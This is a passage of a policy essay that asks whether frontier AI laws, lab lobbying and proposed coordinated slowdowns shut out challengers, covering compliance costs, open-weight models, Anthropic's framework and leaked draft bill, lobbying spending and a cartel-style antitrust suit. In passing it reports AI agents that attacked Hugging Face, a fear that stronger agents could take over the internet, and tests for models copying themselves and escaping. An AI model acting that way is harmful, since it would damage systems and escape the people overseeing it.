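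A required delay can even keep a cautious company from losing customers to faster competitors. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the act, described a company that tests for six months while its competitor tests for three and launches first. The cautious company loses customers, so it tests for three months next time, then two, then one. Bores argued that a minimum standard for everyone removes this pressure. But the RAISE Act doesn't set a minimum testing time, so a developer could still gain by testing less.

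Delays also harm customers. In June 2026, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The British government then began to study how losing access to such models would affect Britain's economy and security, partly because even a short delay might lower productivity and make companies more vulnerable to cyberattacks. Amodei's proposed pause of 60 to 90 days would affect customers less directly, because it would restrict the use of a new model to build its successor.

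### Custom models inside businesses

Businesses increasingly adapt small models to their own work, such as sorting insurance claims or answering questions about a product. VandeHei and Allen reported that Sacks wrote that compliance "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models".

He would be right if a law required a separate evaluation of each custom model. A bank with 50 custom models would pay $15 million for 50 audits at $300,000 each, the bottom of the range in *Frontier AI Auditing*. An incumbent that sold the bank access to one general model would need only one audit. Many businesses would give up their custom models and buy the incumbent's. A per-model rule could therefore raise rivals' costs even if the audit price were the same for everyone.

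But the frontier laws in force don't require 50 audits. The bank hasn't trained a frontier model, and under the EU's guidelines, light fine-tuning generally doesn't make it a developer. Even the first version of the RAISE Act, which covered some distilled models, applied only to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025).

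Working out whether a law applies can be expensive in itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that lawmakers would have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computing used to create synthetic training data. States could decide differently, so the same model might be above the threshold in New York and below it in California. A bank with 50 small models would be far below both thresholds, but a challenger training a model with close to 10^26 FLOP might need a lawyer to determine whether the laws apply.

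Sacks's objection applies better to laws about how businesses use AI, because ordinary businesses would have to comply with them even if they had never trained a model. Germany's statistical office estimated in 2024 that complying with the EU AI Act would cost roughly $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year afterwards for a high-risk system, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. The Act's rules for frontier models are separate. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) criticised a bill on automated decisions with definitions so broad that a state agency warned it might cover Excel workbooks.

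Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. This is a good argument against automatically exempting every small model, but it does not justify a full audit for a claims-sorting model that has no dangerous abilities.

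Testing the original model can address part of the risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors who want more certainty be allowed to fine-tune a model or test it without its safeguards. They can then see what users might get the model to do, at the cost of one evaluation instead of 50. They would still miss dangerous abilities that a business adds later with its own data.

### Open-weight models

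Critics say open-weight developers cannot comply with rules that depend on controlling a model after its release. These developers cannot switch off downloaded copies, see what people do with them or make anyone install a safer version. No amount of money would change that, so a law that required any of these things would amount to a ban on releasing open weights.

A shutdown requirement can be narrower. The final text of SB 1047 required developers to have a shutdown capability only for the copies they controlled. California lawmakers then weakened the idea in SB 53. According to the California State Assembly analysis, an early draft required developers only to disclose whether they could shut down models they controlled.

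An open-weight developer can do most of what the state laws require. It can publish a framework, test the model before release and report the incidents it learns about. Publishing the weights even makes some duties easier. The developer has to protect the weights only until release, and anyone can check that the published file is the one an auditor tested. But an auditor cannot monitor how thousands of other companies run the model, which rules out the continuous checks in the most demanding kinds of audit.

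Open-weight developers face a greater disadvantage when a test finds a danger. If a model can help someone make a weapon, a company that runs it on its own servers can block those requests, ban users and improve the filters later. An open-weight developer could pay the same $300,000 for the same test, get the same result, and have to retrain the model or not release it at all.

Safety advocates see that difference as a reason for more caution, because a developer that cannot correct a mistake after release should look for dangers beforehand. In the August post archived by The Code, Amodei similarly supported testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier, and he wanted rules that left room for them.

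This argument is a better justification for stricter tests before release than for duties nobody can perform afterwards. It is less clear whether it justifies liability of the kind in the draft SAFE AI Act. If an open-weight developer had to pay for harm from copies that others had altered, it could owe much more than a closed developer, and it would have no way to limit that risk after release.

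### Compared with chips, data and staff

The cost of chips and researchers keeps far more companies out of frontier AI than the cost of compliance does. Epoch AI found that hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing a frontier model, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. For a model that cost $1 billion, that would be at least $470 million for hardware, $290 million for staff and $20 million for energy. Even the energy would cost nearly ten times as much as the $2.1 million for compliance.

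Data can be expensive too. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it had collected for training. Few challengers could have survived paying that settlement, which was more than 700 times the yearly compliance cost in the table.

Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American companies building frontier systems in 2025, before the state laws took effect. Amodei has argued that AI concentrates power because of the computing it needs, not because of regulation. The low count supports his explanation, but it also means that the few challengers able to raise enough money matter a great deal to competition.

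Kahn compares AI companies to restaurants. Large chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, so an advantage in compliance need not end competition. The comparison is less reassuring for frontier AI, where a rule that discouraged two challengers could remove much of the competition.

Compliance costs will also matter more to some challengers as computing gets cheaper. If the price of a 10^26 FLOP training run fell from $140 million to $35 million, a fixed compliance cost of $2.1 million would rise from 1.5% to 6% of the training cost. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that automation could also make audits cheaper, but that auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing as models become more dangerous.

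## What have the companies lobbied for?

Most large AI developers say they want regulation. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta have usually lobbied to make particular bills less strict or to replace state laws with one federal standard. Anthropic has supported more safety laws than any of them, although the federal bill it circulated in the autumn of 2026 was weaker than one already before Congress. Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, has opposed most of these laws and has paid for campaigns against politicians who support them.

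### Licences in Washington, lighter rules in Brussels

In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license models above some level of capability and withdraw the licence of any developer that broke the rules. The agency would also set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and outside experts would check compliance. Altman added that the rules should leave room for startups and open-source developers. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, also called for licensing later that month. Google instead told the Commerce Department in June that existing agencies should regulate AI in their own fields.

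OpenAI lobbied for lighter rules in Brussels. In 2022, it sent EU officials a paper arguing that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system in itself, and *Time* magazine published the paper in June 2023. A high-risk label would have brought strict duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave general-purpose models a separate set of duties instead. Altman also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, but he took this back within days.

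Altman's support for licensing was compatible with OpenAI's lobbying in Europe, since he wanted licences only for models far more capable than GPT-3. But the European rules that OpenAI tried to soften would have applied to products it was already selling. By May 2025 Altman had dropped the licensing idea too, and told another Senate committee that requiring official approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

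Challengers lobbied in Brussels too. Two experts Wei and colleagues interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy* independently brought up Mistral. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former senior French official, had lobbied for a provision that would exempt the company from some of the EU AI Act's requirements.

### The fight over SB 1047

SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given a well-funded startup the same duties as Google. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, even though it could have burdened their challengers.

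OpenAI wrote in August 2024 that California's SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead. Meta argued that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open-weight models by making them responsible for what others did with those models. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill on behalf of startups, but it also owned shares in OpenAI and so had a stake in an established company.

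Anthropic first said it would support SB 1047 only with amendments. It wanted the bill to drop a proposed state agency and to punish companies for catastrophes they caused, rather than enforce detailed rules before any harm occurred. Legislators made many of these changes. In August, Amodei told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic wasn't certain. Anthropic came closest of the large labs to supporting the bill, but it had also helped to weaken it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then a challenger, supported the bill.

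These positions are hard to explain if the bill's main effect was to protect incumbents. The three largest opponents evidently expected it to hurt them.

### Support for the transparency laws

The bills that followed SB 1047 dropped its most controversial parts, such as liability for developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They focused on making companies publish what they were doing about catastrophic risks.

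In September 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. It wrote in support that it already published its safety policy and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken similar approaches. It warned that without a law, labs might face growing pressure to cut back on safety work and disclosure, and it praised the exemptions for startups. Anthropic was asking California to require what the company already did, which is the easiest way to gain from a rule, according to economic theory. The gain was probably small, because its main rivals were doing much the same.

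OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. That would have saved companies some duplicate paperwork. It would also have spared OpenAI, which had signed both, almost all the cost of complying with the law, but not Meta, which had refused to sign the European code.

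In New York, OpenAI pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to match California's law rather than go beyond it, according to Terms.Law (2026). The final RAISE Act largely matched it, after amendments that helped rich startups as well as OpenAI. Anthropic's Jack Clark had also criticised an early version, warning that large fines for minor violations could hurt smaller companies. Amodei later listed RAISE among the laws that Anthropic had helped pass.

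OpenAI and Anthropic both backed Illinois's SB 315, which requires yearly outside audits. OpenAI also supported another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from lawsuits over catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic lobbied privately to change or defeat that bill, and its head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", Gizmodo reported.

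*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills up to June 2026. The strictest bills had failed, while more modest ones that matched existing industry practice had become law. Legislators may have copied that practice because they knew companies could follow it. But the result is closer to the weak rules that some people fear industry influence will produce than to a licensing system that shuts out startups.

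### One standard or fifty

Each new state law adds a fixed cost, because a developer has to check the law's definitions, deadlines and forms. A single federal law would remove that cost for all developers, and small ones would save a larger share of their revenue than large ones. The companies disagree mainly over how strict a federal law must be before it may replace state laws.

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to exempt developers from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Google and Andreessen Horowitz also wanted federal law to override state AI laws. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to keep the ban, the *Financial Times* reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,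 publicly opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Anthropic defended state regulation, but Amodei wrote in a statement that October that the company had long preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws. He argued that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. In December 2025, after another attempt at preemption failed in Congress, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

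In 2026 the companies began to publish their own plans for federal AI policy. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI released a blueprint on 2 June, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. By August each of the three leading developers had published a plan. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised all three plans because none would require a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. The group also said that each developer had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments in the previous two years.

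OpenAI also pursued uniformity without Congress, through states copying one another's laws until the copies add up to a national standard. In July 2026 its global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), called this approach "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Anthropic prefers each state to go further than the one before. Illinois's law satisfied both companies, because its audits went further than California's law and OpenAI was content for other states to copy them. Massachusetts then proposed stricter rules than Illinois's.

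### The Massachusetts dispute

In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill that would require an independent evaluation of frontier models for catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. According to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026), the bill would require an audit similar to the yearly compliance audit in Illinois, but the evaluators would also judge for themselves whether a model could cause a catastrophe, whatever the developer's framework says. The findings would be public, although the state could not use them to stop development.

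Anthropic called the Massachusetts AI safety bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", and Fernandez wrote that it would let innovation continue. OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which summarised The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. OpenAI wants other states to copy Illinois, and argues that frequent reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the attacks legislators fear.

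The price of the evaluations can hardly explain the opposition. Three a year at $1 million each would cost $3 million, and the bill covers only labs with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026). Even the smallest would therefore spend less than 0.6% of its revenue. Delay is a more serious objection, since a few weeks can cost a leading lab hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. But developers would not need permission to release a model, so any delay would come from the work of the review itself, such as giving evaluators access and answering their questions.

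An embarrassing public finding could also drive away a company's customers, and every lab would face that risk three times a year. Anthropic may be more confident than OpenAI about the results. The revenue threshold means that the bill would raise costs for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic itself but not for startups, so if Anthropic hopes to hurt a competitor with the bill, that competitor is another incumbent.

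Both companies have lobbied Massachusetts legislators over the final text, CFi.CN reported. The House voted 148 to 2 for its own version of the bill, which has no rules for frontier AI, and negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to agree since 30 July. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) explains that the bill will die if they don't finish before the session ends on 5 January 2027.

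### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Anthropic's federal proposal goes further than any state law. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that disclosure had been the right goal while nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. He thought this had changed after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He now wanted the government to treat frontier models like aircraft, which must pass technical tests and which regulators can ground.

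The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published with the essay, would require developers to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Developers would publish the results, along with a report on their overall risks every six months. An outside evaluator would read the unredacted report, test the company's most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement with the company's conclusions.

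Amodei's essay mentioned only a compute threshold, but the framework adds a financial one, which makes it easier on challengers. It would cover a company only if it trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup that spent $200 million a year and earned $100 million would have no duties, even if its model were at the frontier. The framework also closes most of the "Ilya loophole", because a lab with no product would be covered once its spending passed $1 billion.

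The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as companies the rules would cover. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* still predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. With thresholds that high, a more plausible charge is that the rules would favour whichever incumbent was best prepared for them.

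### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own, and a spokesperson said it was in line with the framework, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). But the draft differs from the framework in important ways.

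| | Framework, June 2026 | Leaked draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can evaluate | Evaluators who prove their independence; the government might license them, rate them and assign them at random | Anyone who registers with the Commerce Department and certifies themselves |
| Who pays | Suggests public money or a common industry fund | The lab may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result |
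| Grounds for blocking a model | A significant risk of catastrophe, or a missing or unreliable evaluation | An imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Who can block it | A government agency, either directly or through a court | Only a federal judge in Washington, DC, at the Commerce Department's request |
| State laws | Stay in force unless the federal regime is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Federal law overrides state rules on frontier disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
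| Later changes | An agency reviews the scope every year and can update guidance | The Commerce Department can never set standards for evaluators or for safe models |

Safety advocates attacked the draft within hours. Hashim reported that Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI objected that without licences, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The framework had warned of this problem, which it called "evaluator shopping", and proposed random assignment to address it. Challengers could more easily afford cheap audits, but the government would learn little from them about any model.

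The critics' other main complaint was about the draft's rules for blocking a model. The judge would have to decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. The draft also stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

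The draft had some strengths. Hashim judged its rules on company security better than the FRONTIER Act's, and it dealt with containment failures and automated AI research. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it left laws on child safety and civil rights alone. The framework had also listed a court order as one possible safeguard against abuse by officials, but as an option that could be combined with emergency powers and strong evaluators, and the draft had neither.

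Hashim and other critics suspected that Anthropic was mainly protecting itself from the Trump administration. On 12 June, two days after Amodei published his essay, export restrictions had forced the company to halt access to two of its models, and it could not restore access until 1 July. The draft would have allowed only the Commerce Department to suspend a model, and only through a judge. That experience gave Anthropic a reason to want courts involved even if it was not trying to harm its competitors.

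Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a long post, which *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and disputes. Cimino wrote that the draft was a first attempt to put the framework into legal language and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He said the preemption wording was not precise enough, and that the company would change it to leave states a larger role in areas such as standards for evaluators. But he also warned that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a law that put no limits on state or federal regulation.

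Cimino wrote that courts should be able to block a model quickly in an emergency, as they can act against dangerous workplaces or chemicals, but that officials could abuse a power to halt models. Mowshowitz replied that the workplace safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order before the company has been notified, and that AI could do damage nobody can undo. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court later. Officials might also have little independent evidence to show the judge, because the lab would choose its own evaluator.

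Cimino also said that the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. That is hard to reconcile with its ban on suspensions by any other department, so a court might have had to decide which prevailed. Cimino pointed out that the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion came from California law. But California uses the figure to determine which risks a developer must plan for and report, while Anthropic's draft used it to limit when the government could act.

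A bill with self-certified auditors and a high bar for blocking would have helped every developer it covered, so the draft does not look like an attempt to keep out small companies. The stronger charge is that Anthropic, a company known for safety, tried to set a weak federal rule and prevent states from improving on it. Anthropic moved away from that position after the criticism, and by November Amodei was asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

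### Lobbying and election money

Companies must report to Congress what they spend on federal lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their spending quickly, but Meta still spends far more than either (figures in millions of dollars):

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | about 3 |
| Anthropic | 0.28 | 0.72 | about 3 |
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.4 | 26.3 |

Microsoft spends about $10 million a year on federal lobbying, and Google spends somewhat more. These totals cover every subject the companies lobby on, including taxes, antitrust and privacy, so they don't show how much was spent on AI safety. They also exclude lobbying of state governments, which have passed most of the AI laws so far.

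The sums spent on elections are larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC, said it raised $125 million in 2025. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but has to name its donors. The group's largest backers are Andreessen Horowitz, which pledged about $50 million, and Greg and Anna Brockman, who together pledged about the same. Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president but gave as an individual. The group wants a single national standard and opposes strict state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

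Meta set up its own super PACs and planned to spend $65 million on state elections in 2026. On the other side, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026, and its reported donations to the group have since reached $40 million. Public First Action supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes preemption without a strong federal law. As a nonprofit, it does not have to name its donors, so the filings of the super PACs it funds do not show whose money they are spending. The public knows about Anthropic's first gift because the company announced it.

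Even counting the $40 million, most of the known industry money backs candidates who favour lighter rules. All of these sums are too large to be explained by a wish to save or impose paperwork costs. The earlier estimate for complying with every duty in the state laws was $2.1 million a year, so $40 million would cover one incumbent's compliance for 19 years. The donors must care about something larger, such as future licensing, liability for catastrophes, or the danger itself. Andreessen Horowitz has stakes in many companies, so a strict law could cost it much more than any one developer's compliance bill.

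### What studies of AI lobbying have found

The best-known study of regulatory capture in AI policy describes a much earlier stage of the debate. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024, when no law on general-purpose AI was yet in force in the United States, Britain or the EU. The experts worked in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none worked for a company that built general-purpose AI models. They worried most about weak or absent regulation. Most did not think companies had already captured American policy, although many were uneasy about the industry's influence.

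Only three people brought up the use of regulation to affect competition. One said that AI companies were not yet trying to build regulatory "moats" because their products were not yet a commercial success. That reason no longer applies to Anthropic, which has $65 billion in annualized revenue. Another thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run cost a billion dollars, which is still a good argument about frontier models. The third, a former congressional staffer, said that a large company might want its existing practices written into law so that its competitors would have to spend more to catch up while it would not.

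Wei and colleagues also found signs that many companies were less supportive of regulation in private than in public. Trade associations generally lobbied against any rules for general-purpose AI, so a company could endorse regulation in its own name while its association fought a bill. Industry employed 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, and one expert said that 77% of the registered meetings senior European Commission officials held on AI that year were with industry.

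Wei and colleagues also doubted the sincerity of regulatory-capture claims from companies that stood to gain from them, and cited Andreessen and his firm among their examples. An investor in AI companies can use such claims to fight a law that would cost those companies money.

Anyone can send a federal agency written comments on a proposed rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract every source they cited. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, we would expect them to have cited more research than others. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies supplied significantly more research and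 legal sources.

Tran and colleagues concluded that comments alone give little support to the idea that companies capture agencies by controlling their information. But they measured what commenters supplied, not what officials did with it. Earlier studies they cite found that well-resourced businesses disproportionately influence final rules. Comments are also public and easy to count, whereas interviewees in 13 of the 17 interviews in 2024 cited direct advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners with officials. Anthropic's draft bill reached congressional offices that way, and outsiders could read it only because someone leaked it.

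## Would a shared slowdown or a standards body run by the labs shut out challengers?

A slowdown that applied only to the leading labs would help challengers catch up, while one that applied to every developer would keep the leaders ahead for longer. Not all the proposals that AI companies and their employees made between July and November 2026 make clear which developers would have to slow down. Several would also require the labs to cooperate, and American antitrust law usually forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less.

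### From a staff letter to a speed limit

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They were concerned that companies might soon automate AI research. They asked for US support in developing "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

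By September, Amodei thought a slowdown was already necessary. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He wanted every frontier lab to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could check whether the lab kept its promises. Under his proposal, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach a deal with authoritarian countries. Labs could keep training models but would have to take enough time to make them safe.

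The most specific limit in Amodei's November outline for a law is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab can use a new model to help build the next one. If a lab finished a model every six months, a 90-day wait would make it rely on its previous model for that work half of the time, compared with about 8% of the time under Anthropic's own 14-day wait.

In November, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed a ceiling on AI's capability. It would eventually stop every lab at the same level, whereas Amodei's wait would only make labs take longer to reach that level. In July, Altman was already discussing a "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

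### Which rules let followers catch up

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader, and each lab makes one unit of progress a month. The leader is then six units ahead. Four possible rules would have these effects:

| Rule | Leader's advantage after a year | Time the follower needs to match the leader's current model |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6 units | 6 months |
| Leader must work at half speed | None | 6 months |
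| Everyone must work at half speed | 6 units | 12 months |
| Nobody may go more than 6 units beyond the leader's current model | None | 6 months |

If every lab works at half speed, the ranking stays the same, but the leader has twice as long to sell its current model before the follower matches it. As Ball explained, a lab earns back much of its training cost during that period. A universal slowdown could therefore profit the leader even if it asked for one purely out of concern for safety.

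In the August post archived by The Code, Amodei preferred to slow only the best models and leave those catching up alone. He wrote that this would hurt the frontier labs' business and help challengers, including open-weight developers. He is right about the effect, but it can't last indefinitely. In the example, the follower catches up after a year. If it then continues at full speed, slowing the leader no longer slows the frontier, so the rule has to cover the follower too.

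How soon that happens depends on how long the slowdown must last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. If so, a slowdown that began with three or four labs would eventually have to cover nearly everyone near the frontier. Challengers would have had time to get closer, but the ranking at that point could last for years.

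Amodei's two essays also contain reasons for him to want Anthropic to stay ahead. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is consistent with his August post if he meant the labs' advantage over one another, because labs that slow down together can all still lose ground to the companies behind them. In November he wrote that Anthropic's strategy of getting other companies to copy its safety practices works better when Anthropic is in the lead. As part of that strategy, Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them. A slowdown that let challengers overtake Anthropic would weaken the influence that he believes makes AI safer.

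The proposed wait could have the side effect of helping challengers if it applied only to the lab that built a model. A challenger could then rent the model on the day of its release and use it for research while the lab was still waiting. The lab could try to prevent this through its terms of service or by postponing the release.

### When a slowdown works like a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to sell less or charge more. In the two-company market used earlier to explain raising rivals' costs, each company sells 30 units at a price of 40 and earns 900. If they agree to sell 22.5 units each, the price rises to 55 and each earns about 1,013. Buyers' surplus falls from 1,800 to about 1,013.

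Suppose a third company also competes but stays outside the agreement. With no agreement, each of the three sells 22.5 units at a price of 32.5 and makes a profit of 506. If two of them cut their sales to 15 each, the third does best by increasing its own to 30. The price rises to 40, and the agreement lowers its members' profits to 450 each while raising the challenger's to 900.

The leaders could still profit if the challenger had too few chips to expand, but the challenger would also benefit from the higher price. So an agreement among the leaders to produce less harms customers but doesn't by itself shut out challengers. To shut challengers out, the leaders would have to make them slow down too, or keep customers from buying from them.

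A slowdown in development can also save the labs money. Suppose three labs each spend $1 billion on a new model every six months, mainly to avoid falling behind one another. If they agree to extend the interval to nine months, each trains four models in three years rather than six and saves $2 billion, while customers wait longer for each improvement.

The usual reply to Sacks's point that a company can slow down without permission is that a lab that did so alone would fall behind its rivals. Anthropic, quoted in Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), has said that a pause by one lab would only change who is in front. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from technology, called for a six-month pause on large training runs. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Felstead explains that none could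 be confident the others would follow.

This is a good reason for a joint agreement, but cartel members also lose out if they hold back alone. If one of the two companies in the example keeps its promise to sell 22.5 units, the other can sell 33.75 and earn 1,139, while the first earns only 759. A cartel therefore needs a way to catch cheats, which evaluators inside every lab could provide. Even if labs can't slow down alone, whether the public gains from an agreement depends on how much safer the extra time makes AI.

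A lab can slow down a little by itself. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its six-week training delay. Investors apparently didn't expect the delay to do much damage, although one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since Amodei proposed new legislation the same day. A delay of a year or two would be a much harder test of whether a lab can slow down alone.

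### Standards written by the leaders

According to press reports, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have been planning a standards body. Amodei had already supported Hassabis's suggestion of an organisation like FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, called the leading labs a cartel in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which Cohere published the day after Amodei's September essay became the centre of the debate. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails and that its risks are serious. He objected that a few dominant companies would write the standards for everyone while also deciding how fast the technology advances.

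A standards body could exclude challengers even if membership were voluntary. If it adopted its members' existing tests, only outsiders would have new costs. A challenger could ignore the standard, but it would lose sales if banks and hospitals bought only certified models. Cohere sells to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries, so its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has a commercial reason to worry about such a standard.

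Gomez gave two historical examples. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three credit-rating agencies official status but published no criteria by which others could qualify. The companies whose bonds the agencies graded paid their fees. There were still only three 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In 1985, European carmakers won an exemption from competition rules by arguing that cars were so complex and dangerous that manufacturers had to control who sold and repaired them.

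Neither example quite matches what Gomez fears. The rating agencies judged other companies' bonds, so the closest equivalent in AI would be a small, closed group of evaluators paid by the labs. Such a group could produce unreliable safety reviews without favouring any particular lab. The carmakers used safety to justify controlling other businesses, but these were mainly dealers and garages, not rival carmakers.

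The details of the labs' proposals matter more than these comparisons, and many are missing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's June blueprint explained in much more detail how federal law would override state law than how anyone would measure a model's risks, set thresholds or choose assessors. It expected policymakers to do much of that work. If policymakers rely on the leading labs for it, those labs could make their own methods the standard, even though the blueprint didn't ask for this.

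Challengers may also have no vote. In 2025, Cohere was not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety research and information sharing. The group's six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### The antitrust waiver

In September, Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations between labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

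On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They asked for an injunction and triple damages. Their complaint relies entirely on public statements and press reports, and treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as acceptance. The consumers don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and their theory doesn't require them to be. They still have to prove that the companies agreed to act, because two executives can both favour a slowdown without making a deal.

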